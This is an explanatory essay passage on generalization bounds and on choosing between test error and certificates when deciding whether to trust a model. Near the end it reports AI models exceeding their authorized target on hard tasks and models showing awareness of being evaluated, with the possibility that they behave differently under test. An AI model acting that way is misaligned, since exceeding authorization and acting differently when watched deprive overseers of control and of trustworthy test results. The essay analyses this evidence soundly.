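Developers now train many language models to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. The model tries many solutions, and training reinforces those that pass the check. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certified a lower limit on a model's accuracy after this stage of training, so a higher limit is better.

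The model draws tokens at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. To apply the compression argument, Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model. At each step, they draw a random number for every token in the vocabulary, add it to the model's score for that token, and choose the token with the highest total. If the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this procedure gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model.

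For a model update with a description of C bits, trained on m problems, the bound is

accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √(ln(3/δ)/2m₀) − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m ).

Here m₀ is the number of training problems used to measure accuracy, and k is the number of answers per problem. Zhu and colleagues used 4,096 problems with 64 answers each.

They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The base model was fixed beforehand, so only the update has to be described. Reinforcement learning works poorly with very few adjustable numbers, so they first used it to train a teacher with a much larger adapter. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each to one of five values. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size does not weaken it. Skipping the teacher lowered the certified accuracy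 by 15% on average.

The last column of the table gives the margin between measured accuracy and certificate that follows from the formula at 95% confidence.

| Domain | Training problems | Description of the update | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
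| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

These margins agree with the published range of 6 to 11 points. The certificates are 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so they guarantee that much of what the student learned carries over to new problems from the same source. This is far more informative than an error bound just below the error rate of random guessing. However, the student keeps only 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and the certificates do not cover the teacher.

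Contamination could invalidate the certificate, as it could for merged networks. Zhu and colleagues took their problems from public collections that appeared before Qwen3.5-4B, so some of the problems may have been in its pretraining data. The hate speech dataset was also public before Gemini 2.0 Flash, so that model's pretraining data may have included it.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for problems not used in training, and they use it to certify a model on a different domain. This bound has no term for the length of the model's description. With 4,096 such problems and 64 answers to each, its margin is 2.4 points. Holding out 4,096 problems from the original domain would take less than 1% of each training set, and the resulting bound could cover the more accurate teacher.

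## What a loose bound can still tell, and whether a tight one explains

A bound of 300% guarantees nothing, but it could still be useful if worse models had higher bounds. Someone comparing two networks needs to know only which has the lower error. According to the essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, theorists long defended vacuous bounds as rough indicators of which model to prefer. Since 2019, researchers have trained thousands of networks to check whether bounds rank models correctly.

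### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues varied seven training settings in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019): batch size, learning rate, optimizer, depth, width, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They used three values for each setting and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for every combination, which gave 3^7 = 2,187 networks. Repeat runs and a second dataset, SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, brought the total above 10,000.

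They computed about 40 complexity measures for these networks. Many come from bounds, often without the constants needed for a valid certificate, and others are not based on a theorem. They stopped every run at about the same low training loss. If they had instead used a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fitted their data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap.

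To score a measure, Jiang and colleagues took every pair of networks and checked whether the one with the higher value also had the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, around 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

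A high τ can be misleading. In this pool, a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would reach a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure has an average of 0.11.

The most successful measures are measures of sharpness, which is how quickly the training error rises when one perturbs the weights. Jiang and colleagues looked for the largest perturbation that kept the training error at or below 10%. In one version, they scaled each weight's perturbation to that weight's size. For comparison, the last row of the table ranks the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

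| Measure | τ, all pairs | Pairs in the right order | τ, one setting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 74% | 0.516 |
| Bound for the worst perturbation | 0.400 | 70% | 0.398 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% | 0.311 |
| Noise in the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 66% | 0.292 |
| PAC-Bayes bound for random perturbations | 0.293 | 65% | 0.360 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | 37% | −0.341 |
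| Spectral norm bound | −0.537 | 23% | −0.434 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 86% | 0.487 |

The spectral norm bound put fewer than a quarter of the pairs in the right order, so choosing the network with the *higher* bound would have been right 77% of the time, more often than following any real measure in the table. This is partly because more dropout, which usually shrinks the generalization gap, went with larger spectral norms and larger distances from initialization here.

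The results also show that a tighter bound does not always rank networks better. The bound for the worst perturbation should always be higher, and therefore looser, than the bound for random perturbations, but it ranked the networks better. The measure in the top row is only one factor from a bound, and the complete bound ranked the networks no better than the original PAC-Bayes bounds did.

### Failures that an average can hide

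A measure that does well on average may still be wrong every time in some settings. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) therefore scored measures by their worst performance. They trained networks on CIFAR10 and SVHN with different depths, widths, learning rates and training set sizes. They compared two configurations at a time that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, with ten networks of each, and counted how many of the resulting pairs a measure put in the wrong order.

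Researchers tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs. Every measure was wrong about all the pairs in at least one comparison, so judged by its worst comparison, no measure is better than chance.

The failures depended on what had changed between the networks being compared. Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew, but some norm-based ones rose in small networks, the same fault that Nagarajan and Kolter had found in larger networks. Changes in depth were harder to track; one PAC-Bayes measure did well on the step from three to four layers but failed completely on the step from four to five. Width hardly affected the error, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained after Dziugaite and colleagues removed those in which the difference was within the noise.

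The criterion is severe, because a measure that fails in one comparison out of thousands gets the same score as one that always fails. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the comparisons. Valle-Pérez and Louis argue that neither the average nor the worst case is the right standard for every purpose. Someone choosing a network's depth needs a measure that ranks depths correctly, even if it fails with other settings. But someone who relies on a vacuous bound in a new situation can't tell whether this is one of the comparisons it gets wrong.

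The two studies also differ on which measures work. Jiang and colleagues found several that ranked CIFAR10 networks of different depths well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance, even on average. Most of the networks in the first study used dropout and those in the second did not, which may explain part of the difference.

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine, a type of classifier, to show how a measure can track risk without causing it. The simplest version computes the dot product of a weight vector w with the input and uses the sign to predict the class. Training picks the shortest w that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Classes that are far apart need only a short w, so a bound that grows with the length of w can track the risk closely across datasets. Doubling w after training doubles that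 bound but changes none of the predictions. The length results from the data and the training rule, and it stops tracking the risk once someone changes it directly.

### Choosing networks by their certificates

Valid certificates have ranked networks better than these measures, at least when the networks are similar. In 600 runs on digit data by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, certificates tracked test errors as six settings varied: the spread of the prior, the dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum for both the prior and the posterior. The relation was weaker for the network with the posterior's mean weights and noisier for less accurate networks. In another experiment, they fixed these settings, varied the number of layers and units, and again found a roughly linear trend.

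All 600 networks had learned priors, so each certificate was little more than the result of testing the prior, plus a nearly constant margin. The error on an ordinary validation set would track the test error for much the same reason.

Without a learned prior, certificates can rank a less accurate network above a more accurate one. Among fully connected digit networks with a data-free prior, the quadratic objective gave a lower certificate than Bayes-by-Backprop (31.6% versus 55.2%) but about three times the test error (9.2% versus 2.9%).

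Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also selected a less accurate network when they used certificates to tune Bayes-by-Backprop. They tried weights between 0.00001 and 0.1 for the KL term, and the lowest certificate always came from 0.1, the heaviest penalty. With the data-free prior, the convolutional network they selected had a test error of 1.5% and a certificate of 36.5%. A much lighter penalty gave a test error of 1.1% and a certificate of 49.7%. Certificates seem safe for choosing among networks when the gap between certificate and test error is about the same for each, as it tends to be with a learned prior. They are a poor guide when the training methods differ in how strongly they penalize KL.

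### Measures that change when the error does not

Later work on ranking is mixed. Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures*, compared measures computable for individual layers and reported good and robust results across models, datasets, training settings and stages of training.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that small changes in training can greatly change how a measure behaves. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as they grew. When they switched to Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. Cutting Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised the path norm to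 between 100,000 and a million, yet the test error barely changed.

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data, drifting down with SGD and up with Adam. Zhang and Louis prove that for networks with certain normalization layers, a training schedule can make the weights grow enormously while the network computes the same function at every step. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights will then rise, even though the larger weights don't affect what the network computes.

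One of the PAC-Bayes measures from the earlier rankings was less sensitive to such changes, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR10, three datasets on which the networks' error rates differ widely.

Zhang and Louis agree that, because optimizers affect generalization, a good measure should respond to them when the learned function changes. They object to measures that change by orders of magnitude while the error stays almost the same, which seems fair. But stability alone is little evidence that a measure is good. The number of parameters was almost perfectly stable in their tests, yet it was negatively correlated with the generalization gap in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

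### Whether an explanation needs a non-vacuous bound

Even a measure that ranked every network correctly might not explain why any of them generalize. Dziugaite and Roy hold that a bound must at least be non-vacuous to explain generalization. A proof that low complexity forces the error to be low would establish that complexity matters. But a bound above 100% does not show that the actual network's error must be low, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that evidence for a causal link between complexity and generalization has to come from somewhere else.

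A theorem that gives a loose bound may have poor constants and still identify the right quantity, as defenders of such bounds argue. But the theorem then only suggests a hypothesis, which experiments have to support. The ranking studies tested such hypotheses, and most norm-based bounds did badly in them.

Gastpar and colleagues want a bound to be a predictive theory, whereas a validation set provides only a measurement. The essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* disputes that a bound can be such a theory, because a bound is a mathematical truth that depends on its proof and makes no prediction that an experiment could refute.

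Dziugaite and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two views by counting any systematic rule for predicting generalization as a testable theory. An experiment can refute the claim that networks generalize well because the quantity in the bound is small, even though it cannot refute the inequality itself.

They also place theories of generalization between two extremes. An explanation based on VC dimension uses few details of the network and the data, and predicts badly. A test set bound is very precise but depends on every learned weight. They call this bound "essentially silent" as a theory, since knowing one network's test error doesn't help predict the error of a network with twice as many layers. A satisfactory theory would give up some precision to depend on fewer details.

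### What the prior has to contain

Many tight PAC-Bayes certificates are closer to a test than to a theory of this kind. Picard-Weibel and colleagues base this criticism on their theorem that the lowest certificate achievable with a given prior depends only on the distribution of training errors among networks drawn from that prior.

Most PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the posterior only through its average training error and its KL divergence from the prior. If we redistribute a posterior's probability among networks with equal training errors, in the same proportions as the prior, the average training error stays the same and the KL divergence cannot rise. The posterior that minimizes the bound therefore reweights the prior by training error alone.

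Suppose a network drawn from the prior were as likely to reach any given training error on randomly labelled digits as on correctly labelled ones. The lowest certificate would then be the same for both. No network can predict random labels, so a valid certificate for them must almost always be high, and the certificate for the real labels would be high too. A low certificate on real digits therefore means that the prior already favoured networks suited to them.

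The example with two classifiers shows that a prior helps by putting probability on the very best models, even if its other models are poor. The equally weighted prior has an average error of 25% but allows a guarantee of 6.2%, because half of its probability is on a perfect classifier. A prior that contains only a classifier with a 10% training error has a much lower average error, but its guarantee is 15.5%.

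Their 1.5% guarantee on digits requires the prior to put about 5 parts in 10¹² of its probability on accurate networks. To judge how demanding this is, they imagine a prior that already sorts the images perfectly into ten groups but assigns the ten digits to those groups at random. The assignment is right about once in 10!, or 3.6 million, tries, which is more than often enough to meet the requirement. If the prior instead sorts the images into 20 pure groups and assigns each a digit at random, the probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which is far too low.

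The second conclusion depends on Catoni's bound. If a prior assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a perfect labelling, Catoni's bound certifies an error of about 2.0%, but the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem certifies about 0.1%. Guessing labels for 20 pure groups therefore meets the 1.5% target with the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. The theorem about priors still holds, but it does not explain why a prior over networks would sort digits into pure groups.

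Picard-Weibel and colleagues say that when researchers learn the prior from half of the data, PAC-Bayes only "witnesses generalisation" that the prior has already achieved. Their comparison of 14 published certificates with test bounds supports this reading. The reading also weakens the contrast that Gastpar and colleagues draw, because a certificate with a learned prior is as much an after-the-fact measurement as a validation score is.

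The criticism has less force against priors chosen without the data. Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on random starting weights, and their error bound was 16% for real labels and worse than guessing for random labels. Unlike a test error, this result shows that accurate digit networks lie fairly close to random starting points, though it does not explain why.

### A prior over functions

Valle-Pérez and Louis study the prior directly. Their bound depends on the probability P that a network with random weights would label every training example correctly. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem shows why P is useful. Take as the posterior the prior restricted to networks that fit all the data. Its training error is zero and its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/P), so

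risk ≤ 1 − e^(−(ln(1/P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n).

With 10,000 examples and a P of e^(−1,000), the formula gives a bound of 9.6% at 95% confidence. Valle-Pérez and Louis use a related theorem that covers a single function drawn from such a posterior. Random guessing on a two-class task would fit 10,000 labels with a much smaller probability, about e^(−6,931), for which the formula gives 50%.

In this approach, the explanation starts from the theorem of Picard-Weibel and colleagues. The bound is low because the architecture makes functions that fit real data far more probable than functions that fit noise. One can estimate P without training the network, so the bound is also a prediction in the sense that Gastpar and colleagues want.

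Valle-Pérez and Louis judged the bound by their seven requirements for a theory of generalization, which include accurate predictions, efficient computation and rigour. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound followed the difficulty of the data, the training set size and differences between architectures, and it was reasonably close to the true error. They call the results on computation and rigour promising but not conclusive. The bound does not depend on the training algorithm, so it cannot reflect the choice of algorithm.

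Zhang and Louis also found that this bound ranked digits, clothing and CIFAR10 correctly, while the other PAC-Bayes measure did not distinguish them. (Louis co-wrote both papers.) But they estimate P with a Gaussian process, which models infinitely wide networks, so the result describes an idealized network that does not learn new features during training. Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that the bound may be stable only because it leaves out things that matter in practice. They recommend using it to calibrate other measures, not as an authority.

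Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that random weights make a good prior for deep networks. In an infinitely wide network, the output depends less on the input as layers are added, so with enough layers P would be tiny for any interesting task. Experiments by Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that many common architectures are not deep enough for this to ruin the bound.

### Compressibility and a preference for simple solutions

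Wilson argues that the generalization of neural networks needs no new theory. In his account, a model can allow every possible solution as long as it prefers simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His main example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power of x. Training minimizes the error on the data plus a penalty

γ^0 · w₀² + γ^1 · w₁² + γ^2 · w₂² + …, with γ greater than 1,

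where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. High powers are expensive, so if the points lie on a line, the fitted curve is almost straight. If the points are pure noise, the curve uses the high powers and passes through all of them. The polynomial can therefore memorize noise and still generalize from structured data, just like the networks that fitted random labels, and there is nothing mysterious about it.

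In another experiment, he compared a penalized polynomial of order 15 with unpenalized polynomials of orders 2 and 15. The penalized polynomial matched or outperformed the others across three tasks and a range of training set sizes. A fixed limit on complexity helps when data are scarce but hurts when they are plentiful. A penalty instead expresses a preference for simplicity, which additional data can override.

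Wilson measures a neural network's simplicity by its description length, as in compression bounds. He applies a test that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2021, under which a measure that takes the same value for real and random labels cannot explain generalization. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail this test, but Wilson says that PAC-Bayes and code-length bounds clearly pass.

Dziugaite and Roy's bound passes, since its KL was 39 times as high for random labels as for real ones. But Zhang and Louis report that several simpler PAC-Bayes measures, computed from the trained weights, typically don't respond to corrupted labels, so whether PAC-Bayes passes depends on the bound. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a measure can distinguish real labels from noise and still misrank two networks that both learned real labels.

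Wilson's explanation relies on a theorem that a network with a short description and a low training error will generalize. He also observes that trained networks tend to have short descriptions, and that large networks can often be compressed to smaller files than small ones. He calls the reason for this a "fascinating open question". One possibility is that as the number of parameters grows, solutions that tolerate changes to the weights fill a larger share of the weight space, which makes them easier to find. In support, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. This agrees with Valle-Pérez and Louis, who also attribute the preference for good functions mainly to the architecture.

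Zhang and Louis tested the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues on training sets of different sizes. They found that as the sets grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the KL term hardly changed. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because the compressed network fits its data poorly. The constant KL term may not be a fault, since it would be expected if the network learned the same rule from more examples, and its contribution to the bound still shrinks as the training set grows. The rising training error is a more serious problem, because ordinary networks fit their training data almost perfectly, which an account of the compressed network does not explain.

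Picard-Weibel and colleagues agree with Wilson that a preference for compressible networks helps to identify good ones, but they credit the compression heuristic rather than the PAC-Bayes theorem, which holds for any prior. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the explanation. Either view still requires an account of why networks with short descriptions in the codes people use are also good at recognizing photographs. Wilson answers that real-world data favour short programs too, which is an empirical claim that no generalization bound can establish.

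## Choosing between test error and a certificate when deciding to trust a model

Suppose a clinic will use an image classifier only if it errs on fewer than 5% of new images, and it has two to choose from. Model A made 150 errors on 10,000 fresh images (1.5%), but the only bound computed from its training data is several hundred percent. Model B has a test error of 5.1% and a training-set certificate of 21.7%, the figures for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' convolutional digit network with a data-free prior. The clinic would be wrong to prefer B because it is the only one with a non-vacuous guarantee from its training data.

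The binomial test set bound puts A's risk at no more than 1.7% with 95% confidence. Comparing two models on the same images means giving each half of δ, which raises A's bound to just under 1.8%. Neither B's certificate nor its test results show whether B meets the clinic's limit. The certificate allows a risk more than four times the limit, and the test results are compatible with any risk between about 4.7% and 5.5%.

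A's vacuous bound is little reason to distrust the model. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, note that most theorems of this kind have the form "if the complexity is low, the gap is small", which implies nothing about the gap when the complexity is high. A bound based on capacity is also the same for every network with A's architecture, including one that memorized random labels, so the clinic can't use it to tell whether A is such a network.

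Bounds that depend on the trained weights tend to be higher for networks that memorize, so a high value is some evidence against A, but the test results are much stronger evidence in its favor. A classifier with a risk of 5% or more has a probability below 1 in 10^76 of making 150 or fewer errors on 10,000 images.

### When the test set is used or small

The best argument for B is that its certificate doesn't depend on the test set. If developers have already used the 10,000 images to choose A, the bound of 1.7% no longer holds.

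How much this matters depends on how they used them. Kawaguchi and colleagues calculate that when 10,000 validation examples are used to choose among a billion models, the chosen model's true error is at most 6.94 percentage points above its measured error, at 90% confidence. That would put the upper bound on A's error at 8.4%, over the clinic's limit. But their figure assumes the largest possible variance in the errors, and errors vary much less when they are rare. The Chernoff form of the bound, with δ split equally among the billion models, puts A's risk at no more than 2.5% at 95% confidence, so A would still qualify.

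Both calculations are valid only if the billion candidates don't depend on the validation examples. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that if validation scores guide the search, the count must include every model the search could have reached. A's bound then stays below 5% for up to 249 yes-or-no answers about the test set. After that, the clinic needs new images or a more careful count of what the developers learned.

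Contamination is worse, because if A saw the test images in training, the clinic knows almost nothing about A's risk. B's 21.7% bound still holds if B's own training data met the theorem's conditions. It is then the only guarantee available, but it doesn't justify using B when the limit is 5%.

Now suppose the clinic has only 60 labelled images in all. To certify a risk below 5% at 95% confidence, it would have to test the model on 59 of them and find no errors, which leaves one for training. The table compares more realistic possibilities, with made-up error counts.

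| Use of the 60 images | Errors | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 30, test on the other 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Train on 24, test on the other 36 | 4 | 23.6% |
| PAC-Bayes on all 60, KL of 0 | 0 | 9.1% |
| PAC-Bayes on all 60, KL of 1 | 2 | 18.9% |

Comparing the second and fourth rows shows how a training-set certificate can be the better choice. If holding out 36 images makes the classifier noticeably worse, the benefit of learning from all 60 can outweigh the complexity term and the looser theorem. But a KL of 1 is very low, about the same as for choosing one of three equally weighted classifiers, so the prior must already contain most of what the clinic needs. With so few images, computing both bounds is worthwhile, but here neither is near 5%, and the clinic should collect more images before it trusts any model.

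Training-set certificates are also more useful when someone needs many models with little data for each, such as a hearing aid company that fits a separate sound classifier for every customer. Testing one customer's model doesn't measure the error of the next customer's. The company could test its fitting procedure on many customers to learn its average performance, but a certificate gives a separate error bound for each model without holding out any of that customer's few recordings for testing.

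### Patients from another hospital

All of these guarantees concern new images from the same population as the old ones. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce ImageNet's original population when they built a new test set, but accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. Accuracy can fall further when the population is changed deliberately.

*WILDS* (2021), by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, is a set of benchmarks that test models on data that differ from their training data. In one benchmark, the task is to detect tumours in images of lymph node tissue. Networks trained on tissue from three hospitals were right on 93.2% of new images from those hospitals but on only 70.3% of images from another hospital, where guessing would give 50%. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the networks apparently relied on such details.

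Test error on the original population gives some information about error on other populations. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) tested many models on many pairs of datasets and found that models with higher accuracy on the original data usually had higher accuracy on the shifted data too, often in a nearly linear relation. If the clinic can't test on the new population, this finding is a reason to prefer A to B. But the relation was weaker in some cases, including the tumour benchmark.

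Two models with the same test error can also perform very differently when the data shifts. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues compared CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet, with a standard network trained on ImageNet.

| Test images | Error of the ImageNet network | Error of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 67.4% | 27.7% |
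| Sketches | 74.8% | 39.8% |

A test set bound on ImageNet would be the same for both models. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) later traced most of CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training images. So a buyer who expects the population to change should ask about the training data, which neither test error nor a certificate takes into account.

Guarantees for shifted data do exist, but they all need some knowledge of the shift. The simplest one covers a mixture. Suppose a fraction q of new images are of an unfamiliar kind and the rest come from the old population. Even if the model gets every unfamiliar image wrong,

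new risk ≤ (1 − q) · old risk + q.

With A's bound of 1.7%, the new risk stays below 5% as long as q is at most 3.3%.

Another guarantee uses the KL divergence between the new and old populations of labelled images:

kl(new risk, old risk) ≤ KL(new population‖old population).

This holds because knowing only whether the model erred on an image can't separate the two populations better than knowing the image and its label. But even a divergence of 0.1 would allow an old risk of 1.7% to rise to about 10%.

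If a new population has a different mix of images but the correct label for any given image stays the same, one can reweight the test results, weighting each test image by how common its kind is in the new population relative to the test set. This requires knowing those ratios, and the estimate can depend heavily on a few images. For example, if an old scanner produced 100 of 10,000 test images but produces half of the images in the new population, half of the estimate rests on those 100 images.

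Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a more general bound in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). The bound adds two terms to the risk on the old population. The first measures how well classifiers of a given type can tell old inputs from new ones, and estimating it requires no labels. The second is the lowest total error that any single classifier of that type achieves on both populations. Estimating the second requires labelled examples from the new population, which the clinic could use to test the model directly.

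Such a test can be small. If A makes no errors on 59 labelled images from the new hospital, this certifies a risk below 5% at 95% confidence. But a model with a true error rate of 1.5% would fail this test 59% of the time. Allowing two errors on 124 images gives the same guarantee, and such a model would pass 71% of the time. Testing on a small sample from the place of use is therefore much more valuable than tightening a bound for the place where the training data came from.

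### Failures too rare for the test

Risk is an average, so a model with low risk can still do badly on a particular group of cases. If 100 of A's 10,000 test images came from an old scanner and 30 of its 150 errors were on those images, A would be wrong on 30% of that scanner's images. The clinic can find such a group by counting each group's errors separately, if it knows which groups to check and has enough examples of each.

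Risk also counts every error equally, so missing a tumour adds as much as asking for an unnecessary second scan. One can define and bound a separate risk for disastrous errors, but these are usually rare, and ruling out a rare event takes many trials.

The calculation for a classifier with no errors on 300 examples works for any kind of failure. Ruling out a failure probability p at 95% confidence takes enough independent trials n to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05, which gives

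n ≥ ln(20) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than twelve years to drive that far.

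Ordinary test sets are far too small to rule out rare disastrous errors. If A makes such an error on one image in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a test on 10,000 images contains none. Over a million images in use, A would make about 100 of them. Training-set certificates don't help, because they also divide by the number of examples, n, and their numerator is larger. With 10,000 examples, no failures and a KL of zero, the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem gives an upper bound of 0.083% on the failure rate, while the test set bound gives 0.030%.

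Interpreting a failure rate of zero therefore requires knowing the number of trials. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it used a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Even ten clean, independent trials would be strong evidence of an improvement, since a model with a 48% failure rate would pass all ten only about once in 700 attempts. But they would also be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, and a thousand clean trials with a rate of up to 0.3%.

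Companies don't always publish the size of their test sets. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) did not give the number of items in the company's internal hallucination benchmark. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can turn the reported rate into a bound. Six days after releasing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

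Test results can also mislead if a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. The results then estimate how the model behaves when tested, and a larger test only makes that estimate more precise. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this finding and adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without mentioning it. Awareness alone does not show that a model behaves differently in tests. According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model voiced so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn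 much without substantial further experiments.

### The case for trusting a track record

The clinic might still hesitate over model A because nobody knows why it is so accurate. Philosophers have long disputed whether that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* recounts that in the 1960s many of them were trying to work out what turns a belief into knowledge. Edmund Gettier had shown in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck and therefore not be knowledge. Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which came out of this debate, holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable, or why.

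Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni connected this idea to machine learning in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). They treat the problem of induction, how to justify conclusions that go beyond the evidence, as a question about which inductive methods are reliable. Statistical learning theory then becomes part of epistemology, because it includes proofs that some methods will probably have low error whatever the distribution behind the data. Reliability here is mainly a property of a method, such as choosing the rule with the fewest training errors from a class with a finite VC dimension.

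In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argue that such proofs can justify a learning algorithm relative to a class of models, even though the no-free-lunch theorems seem to leave no reason to prefer any algorithm. According to these theorems, every learning algorithm does no better than guessing on unseen inputs when its performance is averaged over all possible ways of labelling the world. But many standard algorithms require the user to supply a class of models, which expresses the user's assumptions about the task. Learning theory can show that such an algorithm will do about as well as the best model in that class. This doesn't guarantee good performance if every model in the class is poor.

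The test set bound computed from A's 150 errors needs no such assumption. Once the model is fixed, the bound holds whatever class the model came from and however the developers trained it. For anyone who thinks reliability justifies trust, this is close to an ideal case, because the test measures the reliability of the process the clinic will use.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted reliabilism to computers, initially to simulations. A computer takes too many steps for any person to check, so if justification required checking them, we could hardly ever believe a computer's results. Under their account, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes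 reliability as giving people "defeasible reasons" to act on a system's outputs, meaning reasons that further information can overturn. A's test results fit that description well, since the clinic may rely on them until it learns, for example, that it is about to change scanners.

Medicine offers strong examples in favour of trusting a track record over a plausible explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Doctors also once gave certain heart patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning that such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers finally ran a large randomized trial in the late 1980s, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

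### The case for also asking for a reason

Durán and Formanek themselves don't think that a track record is enough. Goldman's version lets the chain of justification stop at the reliable process, but they point out that the means of establishing reliability may be unreliable too. Their example is a simulation of segregation that starts from random arrangements of people. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, the results are untrustworthy however well the rest works. They therefore require researchers to give reasons for thinking a process reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons:

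- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek rank expert knowledge as a rather weak source on its own, and verification and validation as stronger. A test on held-out data is a form of validation. The sampling argument also gives a reason to believe the test's result, since it shows why a classifier that made 150 errors on 10,000 independent images is very unlikely to have a risk above 5%. So the demand for reasons, as they state it, does not obviously count against A. The clinic has a reason to believe that A is reliable, though it has no explanation of what makes A reliable.

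In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning and places less weight on measured accuracy. He writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a propensity to produce true outputs, and that developers establish it through many indicators, from formal methods to the scrutiny of a scientific community. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They had about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. Durán reports that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but argues that nobody is justified in calling someone a criminal on that basis, however accurate the network is.

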